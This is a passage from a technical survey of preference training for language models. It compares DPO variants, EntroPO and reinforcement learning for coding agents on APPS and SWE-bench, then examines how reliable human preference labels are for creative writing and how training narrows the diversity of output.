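### APPS and CodeContests

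Xu and colleagues then trained Code Llama models on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty (introductory, interview and competition). The PPO reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO, they had the model write five programs per problem and used the same tests to label each one as chosen or rejected. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. The table gives the percentage of problems at each level that at least one of five programs solved.

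| Code Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

Iterative DPO made the fine-tuned model worse in all nine comparisons. PPO didn't help the smallest model either, but it more than doubled the largest model's score on competition problems.

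The results were more extreme on CodeContests, a harder set. The 34B model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the public tests in the problem description were used to choose ten to submit. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. It solved none after ordinary DPO, which trained it on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one pass through that data, it was writing many meaningless snippets.

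Likelihood displacement might explain the APPS results, but bad labels can't, since both methods used the same tests. In the CodeLutra experiments, DPO alone did similar damage, which stopped when Tao and colleagues added a term that directly rewards the chosen program. Xu and colleagues used a DPO loss without such a term, so their results are stronger evidence against plain DPO than against its later variants.

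PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, it reduced the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterative DPO. Three changes brought it up to 44.4%:

- Normalising the advantages, which measure how much better each program did than expected, raised the score to 38.1%.
- Larger batches raised it to 42.3%.
- Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy added the last two points.

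Xu and colleagues ran their programming ablation only on PPO. Their DPO ablation used a safety task and varied the starting model and the data.

### What iterative DPO recovered

On that safety task, a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on general instructions gave safe answers 55.4% of the time after plain DPO. Fine-tuning it on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Iterative DPO, which samples new answers from the current model each round and has a reward model label them, reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. But its answers were much less helpful, scoring −2.96 after four rounds compared with PPO's +1.69.

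On Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO scored 0.611 under a separate reward model, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 36% of comparisons with iterative DPO and iterative DPO's in 28%, with the rest tied. Training on fresh samples, as iterative DPO does, closed most of the gap with PPO in dialogue but little of it in programming contests. A contest program is either right or wrong, so a model that rarely writes a correct one has few successful samples to learn from.

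### How EntroPO changes the objective

An agent working in a code repository searches and edits files, runs commands and reads the output, often for more than fifty turns. Developers commonly run several attempts at each problem and submit the most promising one. Extra attempts help only if they differ, and preference training tends to make them more alike.

Yu and colleagues designed EntroPO to counter this. They start from the multi-turn objective behind M-DPO and add a reward for entropy, $H(\pi)$, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly:

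$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(\tau)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\, H(\pi)$$

If $\zeta = \beta + \lambda$ and outside responses are deterministic, the best policy gives a trajectory a probability of

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)^{\beta/\zeta}\; e^{u(\tau)/\zeta}$$

Without the entropy term, the exponent on the reference probability is 1, so two correct trajectories with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. With the paper's settings (a beta of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.01), the exponent is 0.91, so a correct solution that was 100 times as likely as another correct one becomes 66 times as likely. The effect is stronger for long trajectories, whose probabilities can differ enormously. If their log-probabilities differ by 50, the probability of the rarer one relative to the common one is about 94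 times as high under EntroPO as under DPO.

The loss can be rearranged to show how this happens in training. It is still $-\log\sigma(m)$, but the margin for a pair is now

$$m = \zeta \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^l)}\right) + \lambda\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^w) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^l)\big)$$

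where all probabilities count only the model's own words. The first part is M-DPO's margin with $\zeta$ in place of beta. The second is a fixed number for each pair. Suppose the passing trajectory has a log-probability of −600 under the reference model and the failing one has −400. The fixed part is −2, so the pair starts training with a weight of 0.88 instead of the usual 0.50. If the passing trajectory is the common one, the fixed part is +2 and the weight is 0.12. Rare successes therefore get about seven times as much weight as common ones.

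The formula applies the same exponent to wrong solutions as to correct ones, so rare mistakes also gain on common ones, although Yu and colleagues describe this as promoting diversity specifically among correct solutions. The formula also weakens the effect of the reward. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, DPO multiplies the odds of a correct solution over a wrong one by about 22,000, and EntroPO by about 8,900. Longer trajectories tend to be less probable, so the entropy term will usually favour them.

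The formula also shows that DPO's exact solution keeps correct answers in the same proportions to one another, so any narrowing among them must come from how training works in practice. To measure variety, the researchers ran ten attempts at each problem and compared the model's internal representations of the finished trajectories. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.91 for M-DPO and 0.86 for EntroPO's DPO version. EntroPO's attempts were therefore more varied overall, but some of that variety could be among failed attempts.

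### Results on SWE-bench Verified

In the first stage of training, the model learned to use the tools from successful trajectories by a stronger model, GLM-4.5. In the second, both models attempted tasks from another dataset, and each task's tests determined which trajectories were preferred. The table gives the percentage of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that each model solved, averaged over three runs. EntroPO-KTO applies the same entropy term to KTO.

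| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3 27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | GLM-4.5-Air 106B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 7.1 | 37.7 | 51.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.4 | 7.0 | 43.8 | 51.5 |
| EntroPO-DPO | 4.9 | 10.5 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| EntroPO-KTO | 5.2 | 10.1 | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| EntroPO-DPO, 16 attempts | 11.1 | 17.7 | 57.7 | 57.5 |
| EntroPO-KTO, 16 attempts | 11.5 | 17.6 | 59.4 | 58.7 |

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, preference training added 6 to 8 points over supervised fine-tuning, and choosing among 16 attempts added about 8 more. The entropy term accounts for only part of the gain from preference training, since M-DPO, which lacks that term, also beat supervised fine-tuning. EntroPO-DPO was ahead of M-DPO with a single attempt, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Raising the sampling temperature of a model trained with multi-turn KTO didn't have the same effect, and results got worse above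 0.9.

GLM-4.5-Air gained only 1 to 2 points from preference training. Yu and colleagues blame the memory-saving method they used for this model, which stores weights in 4 bits. The model may also have had less to learn from its teacher, GLM-4.5, which belongs to the same family. Supervised training on the teacher's trajectories had barely helped it either.

To pick one of the 16 attempts, the selector first discards unfinished attempts, then those that break existing tests, then those that a trained verifier gives less than a 1% chance of being correct. From the rest, it takes the attempt with the most steps on SWE-bench Verified but the fewest on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem set. The researchers justify the difference partly by the quality of the two benchmarks and partly by their own observations. On Lite, choosing the attempt with the fewest steps scored 49.2%, compared with 47.1% for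 a random choice, so about two points of the Lite score depend on a rule fitted to that benchmark.

### Did EntroPO beat online reinforcement learning?

Yu and colleagues' best run scored 60.4%. They compare it with DeepSWE, an agent trained with online reinforcement learning, which scored 58.8% and also used several attempts and a selector. They conclude that offline preference learning can be more effective than online reinforcement learning.

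The lead is eight problems out of 500, and it shrinks to about three using EntroPO's three-run average of 59.4%. With 500 problems, each score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

The two systems also started from different models, DeepSWE from the general-purpose Qwen3-32B and EntroPO from one already specialised for code. EntroPO learned from a stronger teacher in both training stages, while DeepSWE went straight to reinforcement learning. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSWE at 42.2% with one attempt and 59.0% with sixteen, a gain of about 17 points, twice as much as EntroPO gained from extra attempts. This doesn't support the idea that EntroPO won by preserving diversity. It also doesn't show that DeepSWE's attempts were more varied, because a lower starting point leaves more room for such gains and the selectors were different.

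The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs the loop, may matter more than the training method. Song and colleagues list the untrained Qwen3-Coder-30B at 51.6% in the OpenHands scaffold. In the EntroPO experiments, which used a different scaffold and a shorter context, the same untrained model scored 37.7% and reached 51.6% only after the full EntroPO-KTO training. DeepSWE's scaffold is uncertain, since Song and colleagues list it as OpenHands and a later paper lists it as R2E-Gym.

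OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, which makes a lead of eight problems even harder to interpret. The finding also weakens the case for choosing the longest attempt, because Yu and colleagues justified that rule on the grounds that the benchmark's problems had been carefully checked.

### Agents trained with reinforcement learning in 2026

SWE-Master first trains a model on successful trajectories from two stronger models, then trains it further with a modified GRPO and a reward for passing all the tests. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for how the agent went about the task. For each issue, a language model writes a rubric covering, for example, which files should change and how many steps are reasonable. A reward model scores each attempt against the rubric, and the combined reward is always higher for a passing attempt than for a failing one.

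The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified solved at each stage.

| System | Starting model | Supervised | Then preference or reinforcement learning | With extra computation at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntroPO-KTO | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 43.8 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | – | 42.2 | 59.0 |
| SWE-Master | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8 | 61.4 | 70.8 |
| SWE-TRACE | Qwen3-30B | 59.2 | 63.5 | 71.2 |

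The two 2026 systems are well ahead of EntroPO, but they were already ahead before reinforcement learning began. This is clearer with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, because Yu and colleagues (EntroPO) and Song and colleagues (SWE-Master) both trained the same version of it and used versions of the same scaffold. The model reached 5.2% with EntroPO-KTO and 33.4% with SWE-Master's reinforcement learning. About 25 points of that 28-point gap were already there after supervised training, when EntroPO's model scored 2.4% and SWE-Master's scored 27.6%.

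Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the large SWE-Master model's score. The advantage almost disappeared when each model had eight attempts and a selector chose among them, with the supervised model scoring 70.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 70.8%. The M-DPO experiments showed the same pattern when each model had many attempts.

In SWE-TRACE, a reward based only on tests raised the 30B model's score from 59.2% to 61.1% but lowered the 4B model's from 37.8% to 36.2%. When the reward also included a rubric, the scores were 63.5% and 38.9%. The rubric's reward model learned from preference pairs, some comparing a passing attempt with a failing one and others comparing the quality of execution in two attempts. Preference data can therefore help a coding agent without DPO, by training the separate reward model that DPO was meant to replace.

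None of the main results for EntroPO, SWE-Master or SWE-TRACE come from a controlled comparison, which would train the same fine-tuned model once with a DPO-style loss and once with online reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The contest experiments by Xu and colleagues come closest for code, but their models wrote a single program without running anything. Truong and colleagues compared the two methods on an agent and found that GRPO outperformed trajectory-level DPO, but their agent answered short search and mathematics questions.

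### What each method costs

Offline preference training mainly saves on rollouts. EntroPO collects its trajectories once, and a developer can reuse them to try another loss or setting. Reinforcement learning needs new attempts for every update. For each update, SWE-Master uses 32 problems with four attempts each, and an attempt can take up to 150 turns and 90 minutes. If every attempt ran to the time limit, one update would need 192 hours of running time, spread over many machines. The project also had to host about 13,000 container images, which are packaged, ready-to-run copies of repositories.

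Offline training still needs containers and tests to produce its labels, and it may need many attempts. Four attempts at each of the 4,578 tasks in EntroPO's preference dataset would come to about 18,300, roughly the number SWE-Master uses in 143 updates. Unlike attempts made during online training, though, these can run at any time without leaving expensive training hardware idle.

Reinforcement learning also caused problems that training on a fixed dataset avoids. Early in SWE-Master's training, about 20% of attempts ran out of time or tokens without submitting anything, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting tests. Almost a quarter of those attempts had already fixed the issue but received no reward, and training eventually collapsed. Song and colleagues solved this by submitting the unfinished work automatically and giving it half the normal reward if it passed.

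DPO has lost most of its memory advantage over reinforcement learning. It needs much less memory than PPO, but SWE-Master's version of GRPO needs neither a reward model nor a reference model, because it gets its reward from tests and drops the KL penalty. DPO also has to process two trajectories to calculate each gradient. Yu and colleagues ran most of their ablations with KTO because it processes one trajectory at a time and needs less memory.

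Memory also limited training to 18,000 tokens, although the finished agent could use up to 131,072. Longer trajectories have to be cut to their first 18,000 tokens or left out. Cutting a trajectory may remove the edit that made the attempt pass or fail, even though the label depends on that edit. The selector then favours the longest attempts on SWE-bench Verified, which are the least like the training data. Training on full-length pairs would mean processing up to 262,144 tokens at once.

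Supervised training is easier to extend to long trajectories. SWE-Master used trajectories of up to 80,000 tokens for its supervised stage and 108,000 for reinforcement learning. *SWE-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models, including Qwen3-Coder-30B, at the full 131,072 tokens. Training on only the useful parts of a selected tenth of its 32,161 successful trajectories gave better results than training on all 32,161. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from longer and better demonstrations than from preference training or reinforcement learning.

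Extra computation when the agent is in use can also offset what was saved in training. EntroPO-KTO needs 16 attempts per issue to solve 59.4% of issues, while SWE-Master solves 61.4% with one. SWE-TRACE reduces this extra computation by scoring several possible actions at each step and carrying out only the best. With its 30B model, this took 36.5 minutes per issue and solved 71.2%, compared with 63.8 minutes and 69.9% for running complete attempts in parallel. A single attempt took 22.4 minutes and solved 63.5%.

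## How reliable are preferences between two pieces of writing?

Preferences between two pieces of writing are fairly reliable when one piece is clearly better, but much less so when both are competent. Unlike programs, which can be judged by whether they pass their tests, two stories can divide good readers without any of them making a mistake. A developer who trains on such choices with DPO therefore has to decide what the preference label means.

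### Three reasons for a 60–40 split

Suppose two stories answer the same prompt, one in plain prose and one in ornate prose, and 60% of readers choose the plain one. DPO trains the model toward the same margin, 0.41, whatever the reason for the split. A developer could narrow down the reason by asking the same readers again a few weeks later and by showing them a finished story next to one that stops mid-sentence. The table gives invented results.

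| Reason for the split | Readers who repeat their first choice | Readers who choose the finished story |
|---|---|---|
| Every reader is torn but leans towards plain prose | 52% | nearly all |
| Six in ten firmly prefer plain prose, four in ten ornate | 100% | nearly all |
| Everyone prefers plain prose, but four labels in five are random clicks | 52% | 60% |

Stricter quality control would help only in the last case. The first check also needs a record of who gave each label.

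Several studies suggest that much of the disagreement between readers is a matter of taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a separate preference model for each reader on texts that reader had ranked. The models fell into two clusters linked to the readers' backgrounds, a pattern that random clicking would not produce. Many readers had judged only a few texts, though, so the individual models are uncertain.

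In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. They chose creative and everyday requests that did not depend on technical accuracy. Users picked a winner in 78.8% of cases, but when two outside annotators reread 50 of the pairs, they found both answers acceptable over 92% of the time. The researchers had already removed pairs that users called equally bad. They then used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for preferring each answer. Overall, the reasons for the winning answers looked no different from those for the losing ones, since some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity.

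Readers who can't explain a choice aren't necessarily careless. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected real decisions about texts, including book deals, magazine selections, awards and votes on stories. They compared models that predicted these decisions from written criteria with models that also learned directly from the texts. They estimate that written criteria account for at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in creative writing, humour and peer review. The rest may be shared taste that is hard to put into words, although they say they have only ruled out competing explanations.

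### How often do readers agree?

Few figures exist on how closely judges of creative writing agree, and they measure different things. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1982 study by Teresa Amabile in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose.

Fein and colleagues tested crowd preferences on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A reward model ranked 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 10 to 13 people then compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. If readers split this way on every pair, two of them would agree about half the time. Their actual agreement could be higher, because most readers may have preferred the top-ranked story in some pairs and the bottom-ranked story in others. In the original DPO experiments, two volunteers agreed on 65% of comparisons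 between summaries.

### WritingPreferenceBench

Ying, Li and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench, which they describe in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), to test whether models can judge style when neither text has obvious errors. They made it in five steps:

1. Two writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poetry to product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts.
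2. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every prompt.
3. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.
4. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored answers from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative and fit for publication).
5. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same answer, the scores were at least one point apart and the lengths did not differ too much.

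This produced 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. When three annotators score two answers without ties, at least two always favour the same one, so the two-of-three rule removes few pairs by itself. The minimum score gap does most of the filtering. Together, the rules drop most pairs that divide the annotators, so the benchmark can't show how often trained readers disagree. The paper gives no agreement figure, although the researchers measured agreement during training.

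The length matching is also loose. The chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts explain part of this difference, but the medians still differ, at 962 and 792 words. A model that favours longer texts could score above chance without assessing style.

The researchers tested scalar reward models, which give each text a number, and generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing. They also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges, two of which are included in the table.

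| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
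| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| OpenAI o3, high effort | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The scalar models average 52.7% and the LLM judges 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 81.8% reported in the paper's abstract for generative reward models is the English score of a single model. The other two score between 50% and 63%, and all three average 64.6% across both languages. Reasoning does not explain the high score, since the two weaker generative models also reason before choosing. Reasoning also gave the LLM judges no consistent advantage.

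Only some of the scalar models and LLM judges are no better than chance, although Ying and colleagues describe both groups that way. On 1,200 pairs, random guessing would usually score within 3 points of 50%, and RM-Mistral and Doubao-1.5-Pro score far above that range.

The paper's table gives AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B the same English score to the decimal in nearly every genre, and the same average. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match so closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Counting the repeated row once would raise the scalar models' English average from 52.3% to 54.2%. AceMath was also built for mathematics, which makes it an odd choice for judging poetry.

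The paper emphasises large swings between genres, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs and that AceMath got two of them right.

Ying and colleagues see the gap between scalar and generative models as a challenge to DPO, whose implicit reward is also a single number. Their results show that reward models trained mostly on other kinds of data are poor at labelling style. But the researchers trained none of the models on examples of judging writing, so the results leave open whether a scalar reward model can learn to do it.

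### Reddit votes as labels

Fein and colleagues trained reward models on writing. LitBench uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as chosen.

The researchers tried to remove obvious biases from the raw vote counts. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar totals. They also required the winning story to be the later one, since an earlier story has more time to collect votes. The winner was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

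The filters made a clear difference. A 1-billion-parameter reward model levelled off at 65% accuracy when it was trained on data selected without regard to posting times. Without the length correction, it reached 70% but was strongly biased toward longer stories.

With the full procedure, the best scalar reward model agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs, and the best generative one did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest LLM judge without special training, reached 73%. Training a generative model to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%, the opposite of what *Beyond Correctness* would predict. A reward model's training data probably matters more than whether it gives a score or an explanation.

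A vote is still weak evidence of preference, because nobody had to read both stories and people also vote for social reasons. The closest totals the filters allow are 14 votes to 10. If 24 people voted by tossing a coin, the split would be at least that uneven 54% of the time. Fein and colleagues add that Reddit's users are reportedly more likely to be male, educated and middle-aged. Researchers still rely on both benchmarks. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests reward models on LitBench, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench.

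The reward model that reached 78% on Reddit stories did less well in the test with people, where its top-rated stories won only 57% of choices. That test should have been easy, because it compared the stories the model rated best and worst out of 64. Stories by the same language model may differ less in quality than stories by different people, and the crowd-workers may have had different tastes from Reddit's voters.

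### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected enough ratings to show how raters' opinions varied. They took 50 open-ended prompts from a collection of real requests to chatbots, 58% of which asked for creative content. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the answers in each of 500 pairs, for a total of 31,250 judgments.

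Three labels can all agree on a pair that would divide a larger group of readers. The twenty-five readers in this study were enough to reveal such divisions, and they often disagreed. On some pairs, their responses were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. The scores correlated less strongly with human ratings when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. A reward model can therefore give clearly different scores to two answers that people like equally on average. If those scores become DPO labels, the policy learns to avoid one of the answers even though people like it as much as the other.

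Some of this drop is a statistical effect. When answers differ little in quality, random error makes up a larger share of the differences between their average human ratings, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate less well with those averages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 25 has a margin of error of about 0.4.

### Training policies on a model of the votes

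A reward model trained on votes can label any number of new stories. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October, tested what happens when policies train on these labels. They used a chain of models from the Qwen3 family:

1. A 32-billion-parameter model, called Gold, learned from 21,000 LitBench pairs. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.
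2. Smaller judges learned from Gold's labels. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first.
3. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge chose between them, and the policy trained on that choice with online DPO.
4. Gold compared the resulting stories and gave each policy an Elo rating, the kind used in chess.

Errors can build up along this chain. The 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before judging agreed with Gold 83% of the time. If its mistakes were independent of Gold's, it would match the original votes on only 69% of pairs.

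Judges that reasoned were more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size on fixed pairs of human stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. Across all eight, the policies trained with verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual scale. In another test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor way to choose a labeller for DPO, because the policy's own stories soon differ from those in the set.

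The experiment doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, since the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Gold is a verdict-only model too, so it may share the preferences of the judges it favoured. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, it chose the verdict-only policy's story in 42, close to an even split.

The ratings also did not reflect an obvious fault. In one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its highest-rated point began with the same line. A preference label compares two answers to one prompt, so it can't penalise an opening that the model uses for every prompt.

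No human readers judged these policies. Of the four projects, only LitBench ended by having people read new stories, but its reward model had selected those stories from the output of existing models, and no policy was trained. Ying et al. and Jiang et al. collected human judgments of text written by language models but did not train a policy on them. None of the four projects shows that DPO on such labels produces writing that people prefer.

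### Should DPO average readers, filter pairs or model groups?

The simplest choice is to pool all the labels. In the earlier example, 60% of readers preferred plain prose. If the reference model writes both styles equally often and beta is 0.1, DPO's exact solution is a policy that writes plain prose 98% of the time. This does little harm if every reader was undecided between the styles, but if four readers in ten firmly prefer ornate prose, they almost never get it. A larger beta would preserve more of both styles, but it would weaken what the model learns from pairs in which one story really is worse.

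Keeping only the pairs on which readers agree removes many careless labels and gives DPO a clear signal about faults that nearly everyone notices. With few readers, however, it also increases the majority's share of the labels. Three people judging the plain and ornate stories would be unanimous 28% of the time, and 77% of those verdicts would favour plain prose, compared with 60% of the unfiltered labels. With 25 readers and a rule that 20 must agree, only about 3% of pairs with this 60–40 split would be kept. The model would then learn almost nothing about choices that divide readers, which may include much of what makes a writer's style distinctive.

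A developer can also model groups by adding a description of the reader to the prompt, such as "prefers ornate prose". This fits DPO's derivation because both answers still have the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model then has to hold only within each group. If tastes are firm and the descriptions are right, a model could satisfy every reader in the example, while a single style satisfies at most 60%. But each group has fewer pairs, its members still differ, and the developer has to find out which group a new reader belongs to.

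Jia and colleagues tried something similar with reward models that receive a written criterion along with the two answers. Their models picked the answer that fitted the criterion up to 97% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4o had written the criteria after seeing both answers, so they pointed to one answer more clearly than a real user's stated preferences would. Written criteria also leave out taste that readers can't put into words. Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight a preference model gave to such criteria, the less of this unstated taste it captured.

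Modelling individuals avoids grouping people with different tastes, but few people will label thousands of stories, so researchers often simulate their preferences, as in *PersonalLLM* (2024). The dataset in *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) covers 50 personas based on famous people, with GPT-4 guessing what each would prefer. *GRAVITY* (2025) generates preferences from profiles of readers' interests, values and personalities, and reports smaller gains for non-fiction, which leaves less room for personal taste. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) does the reverse, using language models to infer what kind of person would choose each answer. Simulated labels can teach a model to follow a profile, but someone still has to check whether the profile predicts what a real person enjoys. A model fitted closely to one reader's past choices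 may also stop offering that reader anything unfamiliar.

Developers who collect new labels can keep all these options open by storing every reader's choice under an anonymous identifier. They can average or filter the choices later, but they can't recover individual tastes from a majority label.

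## Does DPO make open-ended writing better or more alike?

DPO usually raises the scores that automatic judges give to a model's stories, but it sometimes also makes the model's answers to the same prompt more alike, which researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse. A person who wants one story may never notice, but it matters to a novelist who asks for ten possible next scenes and gets ten versions of the same one.

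### How studies measure quality and diversity

Studies usually measure quality with a reward model's score. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, trained a reward model to predict Reddit votes on stories. On new stories, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the real votes. A reward model with this accuracy can detect a large drop in quality but may miss a small one.

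Diversity has several measures, each with a blind spot.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | counts the different words in a set of answers | one plot told in different words |
| Semantic distance | turns each text into a vector and averages the distances between pairs | a story may be distant because it ignores the prompt |
| Style distance | does the same with vectors trained to tell authors apart | one plot told in several styles |
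| Surprise | measures how improbable a text is under another language model | nonsense is also improbable |

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two deeper patterns, the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening. Both became more uniform even in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Most diversity scores compare answers to the same prompt, so they can't detect repetition across different prompts, such as the stock opening line in the experiment by Raychev and colleagues.

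### How the objective changes three stories

Suppose a reference model can write three stories about a dragon. In A a knight kills it, in B it opens a bakery, and in C one of its stolen coins narrates. As before, DPO's exact solution multiplies each story's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$, and its last column gives the chance that two users with the same prompt get the same story.

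| Readers' preference | A | B | C | Same story twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| No preference | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| A beats each rival 52.5% of the time | 80% | 15% | 5% | 67% |
| C beats each rival 57.4% of the time | 21% | 10% | 69% | 53% |

A slight preference for A is enough to make B and C half as common, because a small beta magnifies small differences in reward. The objective can also favour a less common story, so if readers like C a little more, C becomes the most common.

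When readers have no preference, the proportions stay the same, as they do for coding solutions with equal rewards. Any narrowing in that case must have another cause.

### Narrowing without any difference in reward

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a case close to this one in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. Correctly formatted answers earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. They trained the model with DPO, using correctly formatted answers as chosen and the others as rejected, so the reward didn't favor one name over another.

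The table shows results for 10,000 attempts, averaged over the three attributes. The last column is the product of the other two. DivPO is the researchers' own method, described below.

| Training | Correctly formatted | Distinct values per correct answer | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,551 | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO, fixed data | 9,925 | 20.4% | about 2,030 |
| DPO, online | 9,999 | 8.5% | about 850 |
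| DivPO, online | 9,980 | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

DPO on fixed data produced nearly twice as many distinct values as the untrained model. Online DPO narrowed the output, producing fewer distinct values from more answers. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that as the model's answers become more alike, so does the data it trains on. Both versions of DPO look harmful in the middle column, which the paper uses to measure diversity, but the trained models gave more than twice as many correct answers, and names repeat more often as a sample grows.

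Stories can lose variety during supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures how varied the wording is at each stage. On creative prompts, an instruction-following model's score fell from 1.16 to 1.02 during supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 1.05 after DPO. On one set of news summaries, DPO caused the larger drop, from 0.99 to 0.77. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) points out that most earlier studies compared a base model with one finished model, so they can't show which stage reduced variety.

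Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more diverse than the text they should imitate, and that fine-tuning can raise diversity when it is too low or lower it when it is too high. In Chung and colleagues' experiments on Reddit stories, DPO scored higher on quality than supervised fine-tuning, with equal or lower diversity.

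### Do labellers prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the labels themselves cause collapse. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If labellers do too, the reward that DPO learns has two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + a \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The first is the answer's real quality. The second is a bonus for typical text, with $a$ as its strength and the reference model's log-probability as a stand-in for typicality. Putting this reward into DPO's exact solution gives

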